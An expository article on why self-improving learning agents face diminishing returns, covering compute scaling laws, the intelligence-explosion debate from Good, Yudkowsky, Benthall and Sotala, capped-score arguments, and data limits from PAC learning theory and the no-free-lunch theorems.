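# Diminishing Returns in Self-Improving Learning Agents: The Limits Set by Compute and Data

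## What are diminishing returns for a learning agent that improves itself?

A process shows diminishing returns when each further unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it, while the other inputs stay the same. Economists worked the idea out for farmland in the early nineteenth century, where a second sack of seed on the same field adds less to the harvest than the first. A learning agent's inputs are computing time and data, and its output is accuracy or ability. Its early improvements usually take far less computing time and data than its later ones. Self-improvement complicates this pattern because the output of one round feeds the next. A better agent may also be better at improving itself, so the other inputs may not stay the same.

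### The agent, its budgets and its loss

A learning agent is a system that makes predictions from its observations or acts on them, and uses data to change its later behaviour. Most current agents pair a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) with a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model). In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. A half-finished plan or the text of the current conversation belongs to neither. It helps with the current task and then disappears, so by their definition an agent that only adds to its working notes has not improved itself.

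Every real agent has limited compute (the arithmetic operations used to train, run or test it), memory and data. Self-improvement uses more of these resources, because the agent has to propose and test changes as well as train or run the result.

The usual score for a predictor is its log-loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, averaged over many cases. For a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693 (in natural logarithms). At 60% the loss is 0.632, and at the correct 70% it is 0.611. Without information about the individual toss, no predictor can do better than that. The irreducible loss is therefore 0.611, and the reducible loss is 0.082 at 50%, 0.022 at 60%, and zero at 70%.

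This split holds for any predictor with this kind of score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives it as an exact identity in which the loss equals the entropy of the outcome given the observed input, plus a term (the KL divergence) for how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even an omniscient predictor has a nonzero loss, because the outcome is partly random.

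The floor depends on the observed input, so new observations can lower it even though more training on the old ones cannot. For example, someone who films the coin leaving the thumb can beat 0.611. The floor is also hard to estimate for text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated it for images and video, but could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language even with data from the largest models of the time. Any figure for the reducible loss on text therefore depends on a fitted curve.

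### Three things an agent can change

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into three steps: the system generates a candidate change, gets feedback on it, and selects what to keep. The steps are the same whatever the agent changes, but the resources required and the possible gain vary a good deal.

An agent can train on its own outputs. It writes answers, a verifier (a test, a proof checker, a person or another model) picks out the good ones, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. The training procedure does not change. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slow and expensive, but stable and global in their effect.

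An agent can also rewrite its own code or scaffold without changing its weights. It might reword its instructions, build a search tool, or change its rule for when to retry a failed step. Such changes are faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights.

The agent can also improve the learning algorithm that makes its successor. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on ten research code repositories, distinguishes this from tuning. Tuning adjusts hyperparameters, the numerical settings that someone fixes before a training run starts. Halving the step size is tuning, however much it helps. An algorithmic change alters the procedure that uses those settings, for instance by giving it a different loss to minimize or a new rule for turning errors into weight changes.

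In practice these overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* how its staff went from pasting in short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Much of that code may have nothing to do with learning algorithms, so the share is a poor guide to how much the models have improved the way their successors learn.

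*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a better program that an agent discovers from a change to the agent itself. The two are easy to confuse. An agent that finds a faster sorting routine has done useful work, but it is no better at finding the next one unless the routine speeds up the agent's own searches.

Self-improvement is recursive when the improved agent carries out the next round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost everything, while others reserve it for full automation. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) also requires the system to get better at improving itself, and he adds that a true case is, in theory,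 not subject to diminishing returns. That settles by definition a question that ought to be empirical. Under the simpler definition above, a recursive process may have rising, steady or falling returns, and finding out which requires evidence.

### What a 10% cut in loss costs

For many learning systems the link between compute and loss follows a power law, at least over the range that researchers have tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, here with $E$ for the floor:

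$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $A$ is a constant that sets the scale of the reducible part, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the reducible part shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$, which is about what *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives for the loss of language models. To multiply the reducible loss by a fraction $f$, an agent must multiply its compute by $(1/f)^{1/\alpha}$, which here is $(1/f)^{20}$. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by only 3.4%. Cutting it by 10% ($f = 0.9$) takes about 8.2 times the compute, and halving it takes $2^{20}$ times, or about a million.

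The table follows four successive 10% cuts, starting from one unit of compute and a reducible loss of 1.

| Reducible loss | Compute | Loss removed per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | – |
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 0.014 |
| 0.81 | 68 | 0.0015 |
| 0.73 | 556 | 0.00017 |
| 0.66 | 4,577 | 0.000018 |

The last column shows the marginal return, which falls about ninefold at every step. A curve like this soon looks flat on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted, because every 8.2-fold increase removes the same proportion of what remains above the floor.

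The million-fold figure is an illustration, and it is sensitive to the exponent. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 10% cut would take 2.9 times the compute, and halving would take about a thousand times. An error of that size in the exponent is quite possible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving $E$ out of the fit can easily make researchers underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two, and the language fit in Henighan and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.048, omits $E$. A million-fold increase would also take most fits far outside the range of their data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

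The formula describes what happens when compute grows and the learning algorithm stays fixed. An agent that improves its learning algorithm shifts the curve instead of moving along it. If the new algorithm reaches any given loss with half the compute, the agent's effective compute (what the old algorithm would need to match it) has doubled, and the reducible loss falls by 3.4%, the same as it would with twice the hardware.

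Large gains in efficiency can therefore look small when measured in loss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a 700-fold gain in effective compute removes about 28% of the reducible loss. An algorithm that raised $\alpha$ itself would instead increase the proportion of reducible loss that every later unit of compute removes.

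### Diminishing returns, ceilings and slowdowns

People often use these three terms for one another, and arguments about self-improvement go wrong as a result.

Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of input produces a smaller improvement than the last. Progress need not stop, since under the power law more compute always reduces the loss further.

A ceiling is a level that a given process cannot pass, however long it runs. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs and speeds them up, being run on its own source code. To use hypothetical numbers, the first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. A faster computer would not help, because the compiler has already applied all its optimizations to itself and would need a new kind to improve further.

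Diminishing returns and an upper limit can each occur without the other. The logarithm of compute grows more and more slowly as compute increases, but it has no upper limit. An agent that learns one more answer an hour for a test of 100 questions has constant returns for 100 hours, and then none. Cunningham and colleagues note that if capabilities have a hard ceiling, algorithms can improve at an accelerating pace while capabilities do not.

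A slowdown is a fall in progress per year, and it depends on how fast the inputs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that growth removes 7.7% of the remaining reducible loss every year, so progress does not slow, although each year's cut takes five times the compute of the last. Now suppose a developer on the same learning curve starts with one unit of compute and adds only one more each year. The first addition removes 3.4% of the remaining reducible loss, and the tenth removes 0.5%.

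Steady progress is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because growing inputs can maintain the pace even as each unit of input yields less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same rate of improvement needs ever larger investments, which companies may stop making if revenue disappoints. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) adds that hardware, algorithms and systems engineering have to keep delivering more useful computation from the same resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that the resources needed to sustain recursive improvement will grow explosively.

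Whether returns diminish can also depend on the unit used to measure them. If an agent trains a series of successors, each with ten times the compute of the one before, then at $\alpha = 0.05$ every round removes 10.9% of the remaining reducible loss. The proportional gain per round is constant, but the absolute reduction in loss per unit of compute falls about elevenfold from one round to the next. Progress per year depends on how long each round takes. It accelerates if the first round takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, and it slows if the rounds get longer.

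Published work does not always make the unit of input obvious. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which measures how test scores rise as models are allowed more text for reasoning, uses the term "diminishing returns" when a score gains less than one percentage point from a tenfold increase in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By that convention, a score that gains five points with every tenfold increase does not show diminishing returns, even though each additional token raises it by less than the last. Chan and colleagues instead consider how much more research labour a field needs to sustain the same rate of progress.

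### Where the question came from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's premises imply that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or what resources each improvement takes. If every successor adds half the improvement its predecessor added, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, even if the process runs forever. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if an input the loop depends on runs short.

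Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system uses its abilities to improve its hardware or algorithms, which gives it more ability to reinvest, and the question is how much it gains each time. He illustrated this with a number from nuclear physics, $k$, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below one and grows if it is above one. The first artificial pile, in 1942, reached a $k$ of only 1.0006 and still doubled its output every two minutes. He stated that the example illustrated a simple process and was not an argument that intelligence behaves like uranium.

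For $k$ below one, the "intelligence fizzle", he supposed that performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. An agent that spends $w$ units of work on itself gets back $\log(w)$. If it reinvests that, it gets $\log(w + \log(w))$, and so on. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the sequence begins 6.908, 6.915, and then changes only in the sixth decimal place. The loop has a ceiling because what the agent gets back is tiny compared with what it put in. More work from outside would always add something, since a logarithm has no upper limit.

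He contrasted this with the case for large returns. Human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in cognitive performance, and an AI system could reinvest in its own "brain" in a way that people never could. He called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also described an intermediate view, which he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, in which $k$ is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually. Yudkowsky left the size of the return as an open problem and asked each side to write down a curve that historical observations could prove wrong.

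## Must a self-improving predictor eventually level off?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looked for an answer in the theory of prediction instead of the historical record. He challenged the argument in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so explosively. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall objected that resistance may rise as the system gets smarter. In his simple equation, this turns exponential growth into steady growth.

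To show that this was more than a possibility, he looked at prediction, which any intelligent system needs. Getting smarter in a domain partly means predicting better in it, and he counted self-improvement as a domain. If an agent cannot keep improving its predictions on its own, he reasoned, it cannot keep getting smarter on its own either.

### Benthall's four factors

Benthall treats prediction as Bayesian updating. A predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each (the prior), sees some data, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

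$$P(H\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $H$, $P(D\mid H)$ is how probable the data would be if $H$ were true, and $P(D)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. Suppose a predictor assigns a 50% probability to a coin being fair and 50% to its being bent so that it lands heads 70% of the time. After seven heads in ten tosses, the rule raises the probability that the coin is bent to 69%.

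Such a predictor can improve in four ways, and Benthall gives a limit for each.

| Factor | How the agent could improve it | Limit | Resistance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compute the update with less approximation error | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | Find a faster way to compute it | The speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | Give the truth more weight beforehand | The true prior | Infinite throughout |
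| Data | Collect more informative observations | None | Unknown |

Once the predictor has calculated the 69% exactly, no change to its code will make the figure more exact. It can look for a faster way to calculate it, but only until it uses its hardware as well as any program could. Benthall defines the prior as whatever bias the agent has *not* learned from data, so the agent has no grounds for changing it. He attributes starting with a better prior to luck, which he doesn't count as intelligence.

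The remaining factor is data. An eleventh toss would change the 69%, and the coin can always be tossed again. Benthall adds that more data is not necessarily better data. If the coin is fair but the predictor receives only the tosses that land heads, each one will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

He concluded that an agent cannot keep improving through internal changes alone. To keep predicting better, it needs faster hardware and better data, both of which it must get from its surroundings. If these become harder to find as the agent grows, improvement slows. He therefore thought that the people who regulate computing hardware and data storage might matter more to the future of AI than those who design algorithms. Although he subtitled the paper as a refutation of Bostrom, he conceded that his case was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

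### Gains on a capped score

A simpler argument applies to almost any agent. Suppose its score cannot exceed 1 and never falls. If the agent starts at 0.4, its future gains total at most 0.6. It can therefore gain 0.01 or more in at most 60 rounds, and 0.001 or more in at most 600. For any size of gain, the agent eventually stops making gains that large, so its gains approach zero.

Log-loss has a floor instead of a cap, but the same argument applies because all future improvements together cannot exceed the reducible loss. So any predictor that discards harmful changes must level off on a fixed task with fixed observations.

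Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, proves that improvement must level off in a series of ever larger AI systems. A system's score is the probability that it can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Majumdar assumes that each system can still solve every task its predecessor could, so the score never falls. Because the score also cannot exceed 1, the gain from one system to the next must approach zero. The proof does not depend on how the systems work.

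The theorem depends on both assumptions. A model that forgets old skills as it learns new ones could alternate forever between gaining five points and losing five. If people set harder tasks as systems improve, the task distribution changes and the theorem no longer applies. Majumdar leaves changing tasks to future work, along with explicit rates under different assumptions.

For prediction, Majumdar does bound the size of each gain. Every hypothesis gets a prior weight that halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, and system $n$ averages the predictions of all hypotheses that take at most $n$ bits to describe. Let $\tau_n$ be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that need more than $n$ bits (the "tail mass"). Leaving those hypotheses out changes any predicted probability by at most $\tau_n$. With errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error $R$ therefore changes between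 one system and the next by no more than

$$|R_{n+1} - R_n| \le \tau_n + \tau_{n+1} \le 2\tau_n$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

This is hard to use as a rate because no program can find the length of the shortest description in general, so nobody can calculate $\tau_n$ to find when the gains become small. Also, $R$ is the predictor's expected error *if its own probabilities are right*. A predictor that gives heads a 99% probability has an expected error of 1% by this measure, even if the coin nearly always lands tails. The bound does not carry over to real errors, because a shift in probability from 50.1% to 49.9% can change a guess from wrong to right.

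The logical result that Majumdar's title refers to does not show that a self-improving predictor must level off. Any consistent formal theory that covers enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some statement that it can neither prove nor refute. So no system in the series will solve every task. But the next system can adopt the undecided statement as an axiom, and such statements may be very rare among the tasks that anyone sets. Majumdar does not use this result to derive diminishing returns.

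Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply the capped score to coding agents that keep revising their own work. They call their result a "stationarity dichotomy". If the quality of the agent's drafts has a fixed maximum, the gains from revision must shrink to zero. If the set of changes the agent can reach grows enough for every round to gain at least some fixed amount, quality rises without limit. They conclude that an agent levels off if its reachable set stays fixed, and can avoid this only if the set keeps growing.

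They then ask whether freezing a model's weights is enough to make an agent level off. They assume that an agent can enlarge its reachable set by rewriting its scaffold, for example by writing a debugging script that lets it check repairs it couldn't before. They also assume that the frozen weights set a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed. If both assumptions hold, the agent eventually levels off but may improve in jumps before then. They took no measurements to test either assumption.

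This proof depends on the score having a maximum, not on the reachable set. An agent whose only possible edit is to add the next digit to a file of the digits of pi has a set of edits that never grows. If its score is the number of correct digits, it can gain one point every round forever. If its score is the share of the first thousand digits it has correct, it gains nothing after round 1,000. An agent with an ever-growing set of edits would also stop gaining on a test capped at 100%.

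Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the proof establishes nothing unless scores are capped. They still expect uncapped scores to plateau, because an agent will overfit to a fixed set of tests and its remaining errors will get harder to fix. This is plausible, but they present it as an informal argument.

In a narrower setting, it is possible to say by when improvement must level off. An orchestrating program repeatedly consults the same pool of agents, keeps every answer, and combines the answers by weighted vote. Suppose that even the best possible weighting fails on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the tasks. Then the agents can keep beating chance by a margin $\gamma$, on a mix of tasks weighted towards earlier failures, for at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon_0)/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds. With $\varepsilon_0$ at 5% and $\gamma$ at 0.1, that is about 150 rounds. Real coding agents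 mostly overwrite their drafts instead of keeping and weighting them, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. It does illustrate that predicting when a plateau will come requires knowing much more than that the score has a cap.

Even when a score is capped, its gains can grow for several rounds before they shrink. A score that starts at 1% and doubles every round gains more each time until it reaches 64%, when it can no longer double without passing 100%.

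The choice of scale matters just as much. Suppose the longest task that an agent can finish takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every round. On a test whose longest task takes eight hours, the agent has a perfect score after three rounds and never gains again. Measured in hours, it gains one, then two, then four, then eight. Task length has no built-in maximum, so the capped-score argument cannot rule this out. (Nor does the lack of a maximum give any reason to expect it.)

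### How far away the limit may be

Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, a forum whose members often debate AI risk, and asked for criticism. The main complaint was that he had shown that a limit exists and then written as if it were close. One commenter accused him of equivocating between the claim that self-improvement must stop eventually, which is widely accepted, and the claim that it will not happen, which is the one in dispute. On this view, the range around human intelligence is what matters, and a limit far above that range does not affect it.

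The complaint is right. Knowing that resistance becomes infinite at the limit isn't enough to work out how strong it is halfway there. Trains can't exceed the speed of light, for example, but that limit has no practical effect on how fast they run.

Another commenter agreed that Benthall had overreached but thought he was right that resistance cannot stay constant forever. Mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both grow exponentially at first and then flatten out, and the difference between them is scale.

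Sotala (2016) had already argued the other side in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that this does not show that people are anywhere near them. Weather forecasting has such limits because forecasters have only so many measurements and small errors grow with time, so forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

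His best evidence comes from political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and some psychologists concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock later ran a forecasting tournament on nearer events, such as whether Greece would stay in the EU. The best participants, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, even though most of the questions were outside the superforecasters' expertise.

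After a year, the superforecasters' Brier score (0 is perfect, 0.5 is random guessing) was 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants. They also forecast events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did events 100 days ahead. Sotala attributes much of this to how they broke questions down and weighed the possible causes. So better thinking, without privileged data, closed at least some of the gap between ordinary forecasters and the limit. The comparison is between people, though, and it doesn't overturn Tetlock's more pessimistic result about long-range forecasts. The distance to the limit probably varies a great deal by subject.

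Small improvements that each level off might also combine into a large one. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, counts about 30 kinds of self-improvement, from faster chips to better learning rules, and expects diminishing returns in every one. If each doubles performance and the gains multiply, performance rises by a factor of $2^{30}$, or over a billion.

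The total depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If each of the 30 kinds of improvement gives a gain of 20%, the total is about 240, and if only ten of the doublings are independent, it is about 1,000. Several of the 30, such as new hardware and data, also come from outside the agent. Turchin cites computer chess, where the gains from faster processors and from more processors multiply. But in his own formula, the depth of a chess program's search grows only with the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions it examines, so quadrupling that number makes the search only about 1.3 moves deeper.

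Limits on prediction also differ from limits on what an agent can do. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that a capable AI system would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable events. For example, a traveler can pack an umbrella without being able to forecast rain a month ahead.

### Which of Benthall's steps survive

The claim about priors is the weakest. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that agents learn their priors, from experience or by optimizing themselves, and that doing so is a large part of becoming intelligent. In the two-coin example, if the coin really is bent, a predictor that starts out 10% sure of this needs about 53 tosses on average to become 90% sure. An agent that has handled hundreds of coins from the same mint can have good reason to start at 90%.

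Benthall could answer that those earlier coins count as data. By his definition they do, but then his fixed prior describes only the agent before it learned anything. Most of what people would call improving a prior then counts as adding data, and he set no limit on data.

His limits on accuracy and speed are real, but the same critic objects that they leave out the skill that matters, which is finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce. If reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in their processing speed and the data they had.

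If a hypothesis consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about $10^{30}$ hypotheses to average over, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. Unless such a problem has a built-in shortcut, a predictor has to approximate, and its result may be very far from the perfect update. An agent could get better at choosing which hypotheses to consider on the hardware it already has. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2, which suggests that the methods of 2019 could be improved a great deal, although it does not show that an agent could have found the improvements alone.

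The critic noted that to prevent an intelligence explosion, resistance to improvement would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters. Benthall's list of ultimate limits cannot establish that it does.

The claim about data and hardware is the best supported, and even this critic accepted that improvement must eventually stop if no new data arrives. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them scores highest on any fixed measure. An agent limited to that computer and a fixed set of data cannot do better than that program, however it rewrites itself.

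Few agents are this isolated. The critic expected one with internet access to find far more data than it could process. That was a safer claim in 2017 than it is now that developers have trained models on much of the public web. Another reply in the thread was that an agent needs only enough initial data and hardware to acquire more. Benthall's argument cannot rule that out, because he treated the difficulty of collecting data as an unknown that depends on the agent's environment.

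## How does limited data hold back self-improvement?

Benthall left open how hard it would be for an agent to collect more data. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from examples, addresses the related question of how accurate a learner can become with a given amount of data. Its guarantees cover the worst case and are often far from what happens in practice, but they explain why later gains in accuracy take more data than early ones, and which parts of the data requirement an agent could change by rewriting itself.

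### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose an agent has $N$ candidate predictors, one of which is always right. It sees random labelled examples and discards any predictor that gets one wrong. A predictor with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any bad predictor survives is therefore below $N e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep that chance under $\delta$, the agent needs

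$$n = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million predictors, an allowed error of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to about 1,700 examples. Halving the allowed error to 0.5% doubles the number to about 3,400.

In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) defines the goal of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning as a classifier whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that makes this goal achievable.

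Many useful classes of predictors are infinite, so $\ln N$ can't measure their capacity. The VC dimension, $d$, is used instead. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of thresholds on a line, each of which labels everything to its left 0 and everything to its right 1, has a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the left one of two points 1 and the right one 0.

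Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the best possible bounds, up to constant factors, on how many examples an agent needs. If the class contains a perfect predictor, the agent needs about $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples to reach error $\varepsilon$. If it does not, the agent needs about $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in the class. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about twice as much data in the first case and four times as much in the second.

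The square appears because a single mistake no longer rules out a predictor, so the agent has to compare average error rates. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

Most real problems lie somewhere in between. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, cover the whole range with one formula. If $L^*$ is the error of the best predictor in the class, the learner's extra error is, leaving out constants and the confidence term, about

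$$\sqrt{\frac{L^* d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n}$$

Suppose $d = 100$ and the best predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Well below 10,000 examples, the second term dominates, and halving the extra error takes about twice the data. Well above 10,000, the square-root term dominates, and halving it takes about four times the data. So further improvement requires more data just as the agent gets close to the best its class can do. The constant in the proof is 700 million, which makes the formula useless for predicting actual error rates, but a matching lower bound shows that no learner can beat this scaling in the worst case.

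A self-improving agent has little room to reduce its data needs by finding a better learning rule. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the theory of PAC learning back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984. When a perfect predictor exists, the obvious method of picking any predictor in the class that fits the data can need more training examples than necessary, by a factor of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Hanneke's algorithm removed that factor three decades after Valiant's work. In the worst case, an agent that improved on Hanneke's algorithm could reduce the number of examples by only a constant factor.

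Halving the error can take far more than four times the data. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out the best possible rate for estimating a smooth function of $D$ variables from noisy examples. If the function has $s$ derivatives, the squared error falls no faster than $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of examples. With $s = 1$, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times the data for one variable, 64 times for ten, and about a million times for 38. The requirement grows because examples become sparser as variables are added. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives ten cells for one variable and ten billion for ten variables.

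An agent can sometimes reduce the data it needs by changing how it represents the problem. If the function depends on only two of the ten variables, halving the squared error takes 4 times the data instead of 64. There are only 45 possible pairs, so finding the right one may not take many examples.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show that no learning algorithm works well on every possible problem, so an agent that can rewrite its own algorithm cannot find one that does. Suppose every input consists of ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 possible inputs, and the agent has seen the labels of 1,000. If all ways of assigning two labels to the inputs are equally likely, those 1,000 labels carry no information about the other 24. Averaged over all labellings, every algorithm gets half of those 24 right.

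A program that revises its learning algorithm in response to data is still subject to the No Free Lunch theorem, because it is still a procedure that turns data into predictions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to cross-validation, the practice of choosing a method by how well it predicts held-out data. Without some assumption about the problem, there is no prior reason to trust the chosen method on new inputs.

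But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the proofs rely on an extreme premise, that labels have no structure, whereas the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, assume instead that problems are compressible, meaning that a short program could generate the labels, and find a single algorithm that performs well on all such problems. In the ten-feature example, "the label equals the third feature" is a compressible rule, and a few dozen randomly chosen labeled examples would almost certainly distinguish it from the nine rules that use another feature.

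Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that any learner working from data alone needs an inductive bias, a preference among the predictions that the data leave open. The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that all algorithms are equally good in the actual world or that self-improvement is impossible. A test on a fresh random sample can still measure how accurate a given predictor is.

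A self-modifying agent can reduce the data it needs for later tasks by carrying over a prior from earlier ones or switching to a smaller class of predictors. If experience justifies replacing a class of capacity 1,000 with one of capacity 100 that still contains a good predictor, the next task needs about a tenth as much data.

A self-improving agent cannot extract more information from a fixed set of examples than they contain. Repeated or self-generated examples do not count as new ones in these formulas, although they can help large models in practice. The agent also can't use the data to pick a small hypothesis class and then treat that class as if it had been chosen beforehand. If it tries 1,000 classes and keeps the one that fits best, the formulas must use the capacity of all 1,000 together.

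### Choosing which examples to label

The rates above assume that examples arrive at random. An agent can sometimes do far better by choosing which examples to have labelled, a method known as active learning.

Suppose an agent must locate a threshold between 0 and 1. With $n$ random labelled points, the nearest ones on either side are typically about $1/n$ away, so locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels. An agent that chooses its own points can ask for the label at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each label halves the interval that contains the threshold, however small it already is, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide.

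The same method finds the change that broke a program. An agent needs ten tests to search 1,024 successive versions, if every test gives the right answer.

This works because two nearly correct thresholds disagree only on the narrow strip between them, so the agent can ignore everything outside it. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) measures this kind of disagreement with a "disagreement coefficient". If a perfect predictor exists and the coefficient stays bounded, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

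In other problems, the agent has no such strip to search. Suppose the positive examples fill an interval of width 0.001 that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each negative label rules out only a small range of positions for the interval, so the agent may need about 1,000 labels to find one positive example.

An agent can manage mild label noise by repeating its questions. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the agent can ask each question five times and take the majority answer. The ten-step search then takes 50 labels and goes wrong about 8% of the time.

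Choosing which examples to label loses its advantage if labels become more random near the threshold. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a case where the probability of a positive label rises linearly and the best threshold is where it crosses 50%, so the labels that matter most are almost random. Random labelling needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and for every active learner there is a problem of this kind where choosing the examples does not improve on that rate. An agent testing whether an edit raised its pass rate from 50% to 51% faces much the same difficulty.

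### Agents that keep enlarging their own capacity

In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply learning theory to agents that rewrite themselves. They divide self-modification into five axes: changes to the agent's learning algorithm, its class of predictors, its architecture (how information flows through it), the computing substrate it runs on, and its rule for choosing edits. They ask when such an agent keeps a "distribution-free" guarantee, which means that a fixed number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever the distribution of the data.

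They prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could ever reach has finite capacity. If that capacity is at most $K$, the usual bound holds with $K$ in place of $d$, wherever the agent ends up. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

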